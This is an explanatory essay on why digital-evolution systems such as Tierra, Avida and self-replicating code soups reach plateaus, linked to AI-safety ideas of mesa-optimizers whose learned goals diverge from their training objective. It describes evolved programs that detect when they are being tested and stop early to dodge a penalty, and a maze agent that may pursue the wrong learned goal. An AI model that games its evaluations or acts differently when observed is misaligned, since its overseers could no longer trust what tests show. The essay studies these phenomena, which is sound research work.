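# Why open-ended digital evolution stalls, and what that shows about the emergence of agents

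## Open-ended evolution, agents and inner optimizers

Digital evolution is the study of populations that evolve inside computers. It is part of artificial life, a field in which researchers try to understand living processes by building them. Researchers in digital evolution fill a simulated world with digital organisms, which are programs or simulated creatures that reproduce, with occasional copying errors, and compete for a limited resource such as memory or energy. The errors make organisms differ, and some of the differences affect how many descendants an organism leaves, so the population changes over many generations.

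Since about 1990, many artificial life researchers have hoped that a digital world would keep inventing new forms of life, as the Earth has done. Mostly this has not happened. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, surveyed the main systems, including Tierra and Avida, and described how they typically show an initial burst of activity, then settle into a quasi-stable state with no further qualitative change. A run reaches its plateau when a stated measure of novelty or complexity stops rising. Plateaus also matter outside artificial life. Natural evolution, which most scientists believe has not reached a plateau, produced animals that plan and pursue goals, and some AI researchers worry that training could produce AI systems that do so too.

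### Variation, inheritance and selection

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument for evolution by natural selection to three principles: individuals vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Where all three hold, a population will evolve. The principles do not require genes, cells or even a scarce resource, since two strains of bacteria growing in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

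Lewontin's smallest example uses RNA molecules instead of organisms. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying mistakes produced variants, some of which multiplied faster than the original under some conditions. One variant resisted a chemical that slows RNA copying. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Fitness can therefore be compared only within a specified environment.

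A program in computer memory can meet the same three conditions. *Introduction to Digital Evolution*, an online guide for newcomers to artificial life, therefore describes such systems as instantiating evolution, whereas a mathematical model would only simulate it. If that is right, evolution really does stall when a digital world stalls, though under rules very unlike those of chemistry.

Those rules differ most in how they determine which organisms reproduce. In extrinsic selection, the designer writes a scoring rule, usually called a fitness function, and the program breeds from the organisms that score well. The guide compares this to breeding dogs for the colour of their fur. In intrinsic selection, traits spread only because the organisms that carry them survive and reproduce in the simulated world, without any scoring.

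*Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution* (Bedau and Seymour, 1994) studies a small world that shows intrinsic selection at work. Agents live on a grid whose edges wrap round, and every so often a pile of resources lands at a random spot. An agent senses the resources near it, moves, and takes up what it finds. It uses up a fixed amount to stay alive, plus an amount that depends on how far it moves. If its store runs out, it dies. If the store passes a threshold, the agent splits it with a child that inherits its behaviour, apart from mutations. The program does not directly reward good foraging, but foraging improved as the runs went on, and the population left less and less of the resource unused.

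Adami (1995), one of Avida's creators, argued that a system with an outside fitness function can never learn anything beyond the limits the function sets. Thomas Ray, who built Tierra, hoped that freely evolving organisms would find ways of exploiting one another that no programmer would have thought to reward.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. *The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007) pointed out that every simulation contains rules about who lives and who breeds, and that these rules are a kind of fitness function. For example, a rule that organisms reproduce when their energy passes a threshold leaves open how they get the energy. If the only way is to cover ground, the designer has in effect selected for speed, and the population will get faster and then stop there. But if organisms affect one another's chances of surviving and breeding, each adaptation changes which traits are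 adaptive for the others.

Miconi graded evolving worlds on this basis. At level 0, the effective standard exists before the run begins. At level 1, the organisms jointly generate it, but it settles into a single stable form. At level 2, several standards emerge in response to one another, but new ones eventually stop appearing. At level 3, new standards never stop appearing, which Miconi identified with truly open-ended evolution. A world that stalls could be at any of the lower levels, so removing the score does not guarantee open-ended evolution. Taylor adds that even self-copying organisms cannot invent new ways of interacting unless the world's basic operations allow for them.

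### What counts as open-ended

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new adaptations, or greater complexity, without settling into a lasting steady state. Some researchers require only continuing novelty, while others also require the most complex organisms, or the ecosystem as a whole, to keep growing more complex. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reported that there was still no full consensus on a definition.

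A workshop held in York in July 2015 tried to bring order to this. Its report, by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Evolution*, drew two main conclusions. One was pluralism: there are several interesting kinds of open-ended evolution, a single system may show more than one of them, and anyone making a claim should say which kind they mean. The other was that researchers should keep hallmarks, the observable signs that evolution is open-ended, apart from mechanisms, the hypotheses about why a system shows those signs. The report's main hallmarks are these:

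- New adaptations keep appearing, sometimes along with new kinds of entity. Another variation on a familiar trait counts for less than a trait of a new kind, and Taylor and colleagues admitted that they lacked clear criteria for telling the two apart in existing systems.
- Complexity keeps growing. This may be the complexity of the most complex organisms (the average can stay low) or of the interactions among organisms, as when a food web becomes more intricate.
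- Major transitions keep happening. In a major transition, formerly independent replicators join into a new unit that reproduces as a whole, and the parts can no longer reproduce alone. Cells did this when they formed animals.
- Evolvability, the capacity to evolve, itself keeps evolving.

An experiment with the foraging agents illustrates the last of these, the evolution of evolvability. Each agent also carried a gene for its own mutation rate. Whatever the starting values, the rates fell until most lay between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, the range in which populations had adapted best in earlier runs with fixed rates. When Bedau and Seymour scrambled every agent's behaviour partway through a run, so that the population had to learn to forage again, mutation rates rose sharply, then fell as the population recovered. One instance of a hallmark is not enough to count as open-ended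 evolution, and neither is a single major transition.

The word "keep" also needs care, because nobody can watch a run for ever. An experimenter can report at most that a measure was still rising when the run ended, or that it rose further each time the world grew larger. The number of major transitions may even be limited in principle, because each one produces larger individuals that need more resources and live in smaller populations. Several speakers at York concluded that no finite world could hold an endless series of such transitions.

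A system can also meet a hallmark trivially. If organisms are strings of bits and selection favours longer strings, new adaptations will appear indefinitely, but each will just be a slightly longer string. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) discuss a model by Arend Hintze with a similar flaw. It keeps producing new entities, but they are statistically all much the same. In their revised list of categories, they therefore require new entities and interactions to be "interesting", a word they concede is vague and subjective.

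Separating the hallmarks has a practical use, because a run can pass on one and fail on another. Genesis, a recent platform with no overall fitness score, is a good case. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, counted a run as active if, at the median, at least a tenth of the changes to genomes lasted longer than 500 generations. Seven of twelve runs met that mark. In all seven, a measure of the organisms' complexity levelled off in the same narrow band. Did those runs stall? By the complexity measure they did, and by the activity measure they did not. (Genesis is also a fair illustration of Miconi's point. It has no single score, but it picks survivors by comparing them on qualities such as energy efficiency, which the designer chose.)

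Separating hallmarks from mechanisms also keeps proposed causes of open-ended evolution out of its definition. Researchers have proposed large populations, long runs and vast spaces of possible organisms as conditions for open-ended evolution. Anyone who builds such a condition into the definition can no longer test whether it matters. Alastair Channon, whose system Geb is one of two classed as open-ended using a standard set of statistics, made a similar point at York. He said that if growing complexity is part of the definition, nobody can ask whether open-ended evolution causes it. Hallmarks and mechanisms are sometimes hard to separate, since evolving evolvability is both a hallmark and a plausible cause of other hallmarks. Nine years after York, *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) found considerable agreement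 about the hallmarks and less about what produces them.

### Plants, people and inner optimizers

None of the hallmarks refers to agents or goals. The vocabulary for those comes from AI safety research, chiefly *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training a neural network is optimization in this sense, because a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the network's internal numbers step by step to improve its score on a task. They call the outer search, whether gradient descent or evolution, the base optimizer.

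The base optimizer may or may not produce something that is itself an optimizer. A plant grows towards the light without weighing alternatives, using fixed responses that natural selection preserved. Such a set of fixed responses, which does well without any search at run time, is a heuristic policy. Humans have many fixed responses too, but they can also imagine several courses of action, predict where each would lead and choose among them, even in situations that no ancestor ever met, such as building a computer. On this account the human brain is a mesa-optimizer, a product of the outer search that itself searches over options ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"). The objective it uses in that search is its mesa-objective.

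The mesa-objective need not match the standard that shaped the system. Evolution selects, roughly speaking, for passing on genes, yet few people care how common their genes are in the population, and many decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues call this comparison an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. One difference is that a network in training has a score written in code, while natural evolution has no score, and "passing on genes" is an observer's summary of which organisms happened to last.

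Whether something is an optimizer depends on how it works inside, not on how well it performs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but its designer did the searching. The foraging agents in Bedau and Seymour's world are more like the cap. They look purposeful as they close in on food, but each one does no search and only follows a table that lists one movement for every state its senses can be in.

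### Complexity, competence and goals

Discussions of digital evolution often conflate three properties, though an organism can have one without the others. Complexity is how much structure an organism has, or how long a description of it must be. General competence is the ability to do well across a wide range of situations, including unfamiliar ones. Goal-directedness, in the sense relevant to mesa-optimizers, means choosing actions because of the outcome they are expected to bring about.

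The ever-longer bit strings gain complexity but little or no competence. Bedau and Seymour noticed something similar in their agents. Populations whose tables had 32 entries left markedly less food uneaten than populations with 1,024 entries, apparently because evolution could tune the smaller table sooner. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) treats the relationship among these three properties as something to measure.

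Competence and goal-directedness are also distinct. A short list of rules can play perfect tic-tac-toe, and so can a program that searches ahead through every line of play, but only the second is an optimizer. The search program can't do anything except play tic-tac-toe, so an optimizer doesn't have to be generally competent. A goal-directed system can also be simple. A general method for solving mazes can be much shorter than a list of the turns in one large maze.

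We can know that a system is competent and goal-directed without knowing which goal it has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. Its behavior in training would look the same whether it had learned to seek doors or red objects. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it might go to a blue door, or it might navigate just as skillfully to a red object.

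### The question in two steps

The York participants disagreed about where to start in explaining why these worlds stall. Some thought it sensible to presume that a digital world would keep producing novelty given more time and space, and to look for reasons why a particular one might not. Others held that existing systems lack some essential condition that more computing power would not supply. Taylor leaned towards the second view, arguing that the designs themselves, with their fixed kinds of organism and narrow range of possible interactions, limit what can evolve.

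What the stall implies about agents depends largely on why it happens. If a world stops because its organisms have exhausted what its rules permit, the plateau may be better evidence about the rules than about selection. If selection itself tends to favour small, fast replicators over elaborate ones, that would bear more directly on whether strong optimization leads to general, goal-directed agents. Either way, most experimenters measured novelty or complexity, so a further argument has to connect a plateau in those to competence or goals. It is also unclear whether evidence from these worlds applies to neural networks, since a network is trained on an explicit score, while in many of these worlds selection depends only on how organisms interact with one another and their surroundings.

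## Self-replicating programs: Tierra and Avida

Tierra is a digital world with rules short enough to state in full, which makes it easier to work out why it stalled. Its creator, the ecologist Thomas Ray, hoped to set off a digital counterpart to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 600 million years ago. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) left aside the origin of life and started with a program that could already copy itself. He described the result as open-ended evolution, but later measurements did not support that claim. Avida, a system inspired by Tierra, ran into a different limit.

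### How Tierra works

A Tierran organism is a short program in machine code, the basic instructions that a processor carries out. All the organisms share a single block of memory, called the soup, which holds about 60,000 instructions. Each organism has its own simulated processor, but the real computer runs these one at a time, so organisms compete for processor time as well as memory. Ray thought of processor time as their energy and memory as their living space.

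Ordinary machine code makes a poor genome because almost any random change breaks the program. Ray made two changes to make it less fragile. First, he allowed no numbers inside instructions, which kept the instruction set down to 32. A normal jump instruction includes the address to jump to, so a mutation can turn it into any of a vast number of other jumps, nearly all of them useless. Second, he replaced numerical addresses with templates, which are patterns of two of the 32 instructions, 0 and 1 for short, that do nothing when executed. When the template 0 0 0 1 follows a jump, the system searches in both directions for the nearest copy of its opposite, 1 1 1 0, and execution continues from there. The search gives up after a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions. Ray took the idea from proteins, which find each other by the fit of their surfaces rather than by coordinates.

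Ray wrote the first organism, the ancestor, by hand. It has 80 instructions, 48 of them marks, and it can do nothing except reproduce:

1. It finds the marks at its own beginning (1 1 1 1) and end (1 1 1 0) and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copying routine, which starts with the marks 1 1 0 0 and copies the whole program into the new block, one instruction at a time.
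4. It divides. The copy receives a processor and becomes an independent organism, while the mother goes back to step 2.

The first round takes 839 executed instructions. An organism may write only in its own block and in the one it has reserved for its offspring, but it may read and run code anywhere in the soup.

The system gives each organism a short turn on the processor, in rotation. If every turn has the same length, short programs do best because they finish copying themselves sooner. If turns are proportional to genome length, size gives no advantage either way, a setting Ray called size-neutral. Once organisms fill about 80 per cent of the soup, the system starts removing them from the front of a second queue, which newborns join at the back. An organism moves up a place when it executes an instruction that fails, so badly flawed programs die early and the rest die mostly of old age.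 Removal frees the memory but leaves the dead code in place until another organism writes over it.

Variation in Tierra comes from three sources. The system flips a random bit somewhere in the soup about once per 10,000 executed instructions. Copying also flips one bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Finally, most instructions occasionally misfire; for example, one that adds 1 to a number will sometimes add 2, or nothing. Selection is intrinsic because no rule rewards any ability, although the designer still decides how the number of turns a program gets depends on its length.

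### Parasites and their exploiters

A Tierra run begins with a single ancestor. After about 400,000 executed instructions, roughly 375 descendants fill the soup, and from then on organisms can be born only as others die. Parasites usually appear within the first few million instructions.

A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. Suppose it changes the third mark of the copying routine's label, so that 1 1 0 0 becomes 1 1 1 0, the label for the end of the organism. The mutant now measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45 to its offspring, leaving out the copying routine. The offspring cannot reproduce alone. But when it looks for a copying routine, the template search continues past its last instruction and, if an intact organism is close enough, finds that organism's routine. The parasite's processor then runs its neighbour's code and produces another 45-instruction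 parasite.

The host loses nothing directly, but the parasite is little more than half as long, so it reproduces faster when both get equal turns. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a copying routine to use it. Their calls fail, and the failures move them up the removal queue. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles, as predators and prey do.

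Some hosts evolved resistance. The 45-instruction parasite coexists with the ancestor indefinitely, but when Ray put it between two organisms of a 79-instruction type, it multiplied a little and then died out. Communities of 79-instruction organisms kept parasites out for long periods, but in some runs a 51-instruction parasite eventually invaded. One of these invaders was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with seven new instructions in place of one old one. Ray tested fourteen other 51-instruction parasites, and none could invade.

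Other hosts, called hyperparasites, exploited the parasites. A hyperparasite's copying routine jumps into the hyperparasite's own reproductive cycle instead of returning control to the program that called it. The cycle measures the hyperparasite again and stores its location and length in whichever processor is running the code. If that processor belongs to a parasite, it makes copies of the hyperparasite from then on. Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct.

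That left a community of close relatives, in which 61-instruction organisms that Ray called social appeared. They can reproduce only next to one another, because each depends on a mark in its neighbour's tail to send execution back to its own beginning. Eventually 27-instruction cheaters evolved, which sit between two social organisms and capture execution as it passes from one to the other. The whole sequence took about a billion instructions.

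Ray had designed none of these relationships. They also kept the community more varied. When he stocked a soup with 20 self-sufficient types of different lengths and switched mutation off, 8 types remained after 30 million instructions. When he added one parasite to the same mix, 16 remained, counting the parasite. Still, all of these relationships depend on two rules, that organisms may run one another's code and that a template search can continue past an organism's boundary. Many relationships evolved under these rules, but nothing in Ray's account suggests that the organisms could have created a new way to interact that didn't depend on them, which fits Taylor's argument about a world's basic operations.

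### What long runs look like

When organisms got equal turns, which favours short programs, genomes shrank quickly and then stopped shrinking. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that the smallest organisms had 22 instructions and executed only 146 instructions to make a copy. In other runs, genomes stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, however long the runs continued. Shorter programs were possible in the same language, but evolution evidently could not reach them from the designs those populations had arrived at.

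At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a subtler improvement. The ancestor's copying loop copies one instruction on each pass, checks whether it has finished, and jumps back to the top. The evolved organism copied three instructions on each pass, so it checked and jumped only once for every three copies. Programmers call this unrolling the loop. It helped reduce the number of processor steps needed to copy one instruction from ten to six, in an organism only 36 instructions long. Ray cited this as an increase in complexity, and the code is intricate, but it is a better way of copying itself, which the ancestor already did.

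In size-neutral runs, by contrast, genomes stayed at 80-odd instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another one or two million. They stayed in that range until the runs ended, the longest after 2.86 billion executed instructions. One or two genome lengths would dominate for a long time, until a chaotic period began in which many types coexisted and, at its worst, none copied itself accurately. Then another one or two lengths would take over. In his original account, Ray reported that two communities died out after long periods. He had kept the mutation rate fixed while genomes grew about tenfold, so probably few organisms could still copy themselves accurately.

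Ray could also set the turns to favour long programs, and in one population genomes grew to more than 23,000 instructions. But a longer genome is not necessarily more complex, because the added instructions may do nothing.

### Standish's measurement

In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Russell Standish analysed a size-neutral run of 6 billion instructions. Genomes grew from 80 instructions to 526 within the first 1.4 billion, but he found no increase in complexity.

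His measure asks what fraction of all possible genomes would behave exactly like a given organism. If the fraction is tiny, the behaviour depends on getting the sequence just right, and the organism is complex. If it is large, most of the sequence makes no difference. Complexity is the negative logarithm of the fraction, or in full:

C(x) = lim (s → ∞) [ s log₂ N − log₂ ω(s, x) ]

N is the number of available instructions (32 in Tierra), and ω(s, x) is the number of sequences of length up to s that behave like x. Random gibberish has a complexity of zero, because almost every other sequence is also gibberish. By contrast, the better-known algorithmic measure, the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, is highest for random sequences.

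The measure requires a definition of when two organisms behave alike. A Tierran organism's behavior includes its effects on other organisms, so Standish took organisms from the run, set them against each other in pairs in a fast simulator, and grouped those whose interactions matched. This left 26 archetypes, each represented by its earliest member.

Nobody can count every equivalent genome. For an organism with a complexity of 60 instructions, only one sequence in 32⁶⁰ would qualify. A cheaper estimate takes one site of the genome at a time:

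C_SS = ℓ − Σ log₃₂(n_i)

Here ℓ is the genome's length and n_i is the number of instructions that could stand at site i and leave behaviour unchanged. (Standish's wording has n_i count the changes that do alter behaviour, but that does not fit his own end cases, in which n_i is 1 where only the existing instruction works and 32 where any instruction does.) Consider an invented genome of six instructions:

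| Site | Instructions that work there (n_i) | log₃₂(n_i) | Contribution to complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.8 | 4.2 |

The complexity is 6 − 1.8 = 4.2 instructions. Each instruction takes five bits, so that is 21 bits out of a possible 30. Adding ten more sites where any instruction works raises the length ℓ to 16, but it also raises the sum by 10, so the complexity is still 4.2.

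C_SS is too low because it assumes that changes that are harmless individually are also harmless together. For example, two stretches of code may do the same job, so that the organism can lose either but not both. Standish therefore also sampled genomes that differed from each archetype at two sites, which took nearly eight years of processor time spread over many machines. Counting only the sites where no substitution works took about three hours and gave similar results; the sampled figure was never more than 58 per cent higher.

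By the fuller measure, the ancestor had a complexity of about 70 instructions, and none of the other 25 archetypes exceeded it. The nine archetypes that appeared after the first 2 billion instructions scored between 26 and 44, including one that was 397 instructions long and scored 34. Standish reported only that complexity did not rise, but by these figures the later organisms were simpler than Ray's ancestor.

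This was one run, and Standish noted that it was not especially long; complexity might need more time to build up in the unused code. The result also depends on grouping organisms by how they interact in pairs, while some of Ray's social organisms need three participants. Standish argued that such relationships still leave traces in the pairwise results. On the cause, he gave the usual view that organisms in Tierra and Avida adapt quickly to a fairly simple environment and then exhaust what it offers.

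### Avida and the EQU experiment

A designer can add to an environment that is too simple, and Avida makes this easy. It keeps Tierra's self-copying programs, templates and copying errors, but each organism has its own memory and occupies one cell of a grid. Offspring go into a neighbouring cell, or the parent's own, and replace whatever was there. Organisms do not run their neighbours' code, so Tierra's kind of parasite cannot arise. This isolation also makes Avida easier to analyse. Standish pointed out that without tasks, organisms differ only in how fast they reproduce.

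The tasks are logic operations. An organism can read in strings of bits, work on them and write out a result. If the result is the correct answer to an operation on the designer's list, the organism's processor speeds up. Avida therefore adds extrinsic selection for tasks the designer chooses to the intrinsic selection for self-copying.

In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used this arrangement in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study how evolution builds a feature that no single mutation could produce. Their target was EQU ("equals"), which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Avida's language has only one built-in logic instruction, nand, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five nand steps, more than any other operation on the list, and the shortest program the team could write for it had 19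 instructions.

The team rewarded nine logic operations. Each of the simplest two, which need one nand step, doubled an organism's energy supply. The reward doubled again with each further step, up to a factor of 32 for EQU. Each population started as 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but not perform any logic operations, and ran for almost 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. The team then withdrew some of the rewards in other populations and kept everything else the same.

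| Operations rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they searched more. They tried an average of 21.5 million different genomes, compared with 12.2 million where every operation earned a reward, because their genomes stayed shorter and they reproduced faster.

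Lenski and colleagues could trace every mutation along a line of descent. In one population, EQU first appeared at the 111th change from the ancestor. The organism that performed it had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them disabled EQU. Of those 35, 22 were also used in simpler operations. Most of the code for EQU had already evolved for other functions when the last mutation made it perform EQU.

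Eighteen of the 111 steps on the route to EQU were harmful, including the one just before EQU appeared, which destroyed the NAND operation and more than halved the organism's fitness. Undoing that mutation in the first organism to perform EQU also eliminated EQU. No particular simpler operation was essential. Each of the eight was absent from the immediate parent of at least one of the 23 first EQU performers, though every such parent could perform at least four of them.

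Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had stacked the deck by choosing a feature that could be built on simpler ones, and replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a good answer to anyone who doubts that selection can produce complex features, but it does not help with open-endedness, because people supplied the stepping stones. They chose nine operations, graded the rewards by difficulty, and ended the list at EQU.

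The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine receives 2²⁵ times the basic supply of energy, about 34 million times. In the population that the team followed, organisms reached that maximum at the 306th change. After that, no new operation could earn them anything, and the only remaining gains came from copying themselves with less energy. (Whether fitness in Avida is truly bounded is a separate question, which other researchers have tested.)

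A longer list of tasks would postpone the limit without removing it. Soros and Stanley (2014) argued in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* that no human designer could think up a series of tasks rich enough to continue forever. New opportunities have to come from evolution itself, just as trees made giraffes possible. Tierra let organisms create opportunities for one another, but its rules allowed only a few kinds. Avida, as Lenski and colleagues used it, gave organisms more to achieve, but the designer had to specify all of it.

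### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both start from an ancestor program written by a person, so their histories may partly reflect how that program worked. Some researchers have started without one. In 1990, Steen Rasmussen and colleagues saw simple replicators take over in a system called Coreworld, and in 1996 A. N. Pargellis studied how often replicators arise by chance. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) examined the question in several programming languages.

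The main soup holds 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions in a tiny language, BFF, which can move pointers, add or subtract 1, copy a single byte and run loops. In each round, or epoch, the system pairs the strings at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as one program and cuts it back into two strings. A program can overwrite any part of the joined string, including itself. The system doesn't score programs, and no instruction copies a whole program.

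Little seemed to happen for a long time, but in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, a program that copied itself over its partner took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. The team detected these takeovers with a measure based on file compression, since a soup full of copies compresses far better than random bytes.

Takeovers were about as common when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues switched random mutation off. Only 3 in 1,000 runs of 128 epochs had a takeover, so the replicators had seldom been there from the start. The team concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

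The same Google group has since revised that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that can recognize a single replicator before it spreads. An ordinary BFF soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs. Drawing strings at random took 29 million when every byte was equally likely, but only 450,000 when about half the bytes were instructions. Gradual random mutation also took fewer programs than the soup if the new bytes came from a suitable mixture. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, but it is necessary for a replicator to take over, because the replicator needs other programs to copy itself onto.

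Self-replicators did not arise in every language. SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, can in principle compute anything, but its soups stayed almost perfectly random through billions of executions. A handwritten replicator would spread in them, but the shortest one Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. They suspect that whether a replicator arises depends largely, though not entirely, on the length of the simplest one.

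Evolution continued in these soups after replicators took over. In one closely examined BFF run, the first successful replicator could not handle bytes of value zero, which end loops in that language. A period of "zero-poisoning" followed, and then a new family of replicators took over. In a version of the language Forth, slightly different replicators kept competing side by side on a grid. With the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor, replicators emerged in several waves. The first copied themselves two bytes at a time, and several variants coexisted until replicators that used a single block-copying instruction displaced them.

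Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this may be the beginning of much greater complexity, but call their evidence anecdotal. The improvement in the Z80 soup was in copying, as in Tierra. In another Forth soup, the replicators changed over time but stayed broadly alike, and the shortest ones hardly changed.

In a second 2026 paper from Google, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues gave such replicators a task besides copying themselves. They divided about half a million random 32-byte Z80 programs among 32 niches and assigned each niche a polynomial to calculate. A program that gave correct answers was certain to meet a partner in that epoch, unless it had run for a long time, which lowered its chance somewhat. A program that failed had a 30 per cent chance. Unlike Avida, this system never supplied a working replicator,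 so a correct program spread only if it had also acquired a way to copy itself.

The first replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Block-copying replicators needed only a few bytes, which left the rest free for arithmetic. They eventually took over even without tasks, because they withstood mutation better, but they did so much sooner with tasks. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to detect when they were being tested and stop early, which spared them the penalty for running long. They did this by checking a part of the processor that held the test input during tests but always held zero when programs met a partner.

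As in the EQU experiment, simpler tasks served as stepping stones to harder ones. Programs in isolated niches solved nothing harder than linear functions. Neither a population 32 times larger for a single task nor partial credit for nearly correct answers helped much. When 5 per cent of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, programs spread between niches and solved quadratic and cubic tasks.

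Cicala and colleagues worked out which solved niches had most often seeded the harder ones, then trained fresh populations on the tasks in that sequence. These populations did markedly better on quadratics and cubics than populations that worked through the tasks in order of difficulty.

Evolving replication from scratch did not make the programs better at arithmetic. Populations solved more of the hard tasks when the team built copying into the system, which left all 32 bytes free. Cicala and colleagues attribute the limit on performance to the fixed program length and to the fact that programs could not work on a task together. The list of polynomials was also fixed, and the designers chose it, as Avida's designers chose its list of operations.

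## How a plateau is measured

Standish's complexity measure needs a lot of computing and a way to decide when two organisms behave alike. In the early 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard introduced a cruder method, called evolutionary activity, that works on almost any evolving system, including the fossil record. It measures how long things last and ignores what organisms do. Bedau and Packard took persistence as a sign of usefulness because useful innovations tend to persist.

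### Counting what lasts

The researcher first chooses a component to track, such as a gene variant, a whole genotype or, in fossils, a family of species. Each component has a counter, which goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. If the component dies out, its counter no longer contributes. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, calculated four statistics from these counters:

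- Diversity, D, is the number of components present.
- Total activity is the sum of their counters.
- Mean activity is total activity divided by D.
- New activity is the sum of the counters that have only just grown large enough to suggest usefulness, divided by D.

Suppose a population contains three genotypes, aged 5, 3 and 1. Then D = 3, total activity is 9 and mean activity is 3. If a genotype starts to look useful at about age 3, only one counter qualifies as new, and new activity is 3/3 = 1. The next time step could go several ways:

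| What happens next | Counters | D | Total activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 6, 4, 2 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| A new genotype joins the others | 6, 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 13 | 3.25 |
| A new genotype replaces the oldest | 4, 2, 1 | 3 | 7 | 2.33 |

Mean activity rises most when nothing happens, which later caused trouble.

A genotype can also last a long time by luck. To allow for this, Bedau and colleagues paired each run with a neutral shadow, a second population with the same mutation rate and the same number of births and deaths at the same moments. In the shadow, the program picks at random which individual reproduces and which one dies, so no genotype survives because it is better. The researchers then subtracted the shadow's activity from the real run's.

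The shadow also helps determine how large a counter must be to suggest usefulness. Small counters are more common in the shadow and large ones are more common in the real run, so at some value counters are equally common in both. Above that value, selection is a more likely explanation than luck. In one run, the value was about 210,000 time steps.

Bedau and colleagues then sorted long-term behaviour into three classes, after correcting for the shadow:

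| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded |

In class 3, total activity grows without limit because the number of components does. A quantity counts as "unbounded" here only if the highest value it has reached keeps growing at least in proportion to time, so one that grows forever like the square root of time would not qualify.

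### Evita, Echo and the fossil record

*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) compared two simple worlds with the fossil record. One, Evita, resembles Tierra without the parasites. Its programs live on a grid and affect one another only by reproducing into a neighbour's place, so the only way to improve is to copy faster. Most of the improvement came at the very start of the run. After that, new genotypes replaced old ones without being any better, which is called neutral drift.

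The other world, Bugs, is related to Bedau and Seymour's foraging world. Its food lies in fixed blocks of nine cells, and agents evolved to hop around more of the cells in a block, which let more agents live on each block. At least three such improvements occurred in the first fifth of the run, and then drift dominated. Activity in both worlds was far higher than in their neutral versions, so selection was clearly acting, but neither world showed any long-term trend.

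Bedau and colleagues measured diversity and total activity in the fossil record, starting from the Cambrian explosion. They used two databases, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. Diversity and total activity both rose faster than linearly.

Evita and Bugs allow hardly any interaction between organisms, so in their 1998 study Bedau and colleagues turned to Echo, a richer world created by John Holland. Its agents fight, trade and exchange genetic material, depending on how well their strings of letters match. Bedau and colleagues varied the mutation rate, the chance of interaction and a tax on the agents' resources across the whole workable range. When mutation was almost absent, or so frequent that nearly every child differed from its parent, Echo behaved like its shadow and fell into class 1. With moderate mutation, frequent interaction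 and a fairly high tax, it reached class 2. Diversity never grew without limit, so no run reached class 3, the class the fossil record falls into.

The comparison is uneven. The fossils had no neutral shadow, because the team assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils must have been well adapted. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which makes diversity seem to rise towards the present. Bedau and colleagues pointed out that the fossil curve looks much like the early part of the Bugs run, before it flattened, so life on Earth might be in a very long early phase. They thought it more likely that organisms on Earth keep creating niches for other organisms, and they doubted that a larger Evita or Bugs would behave any differently.
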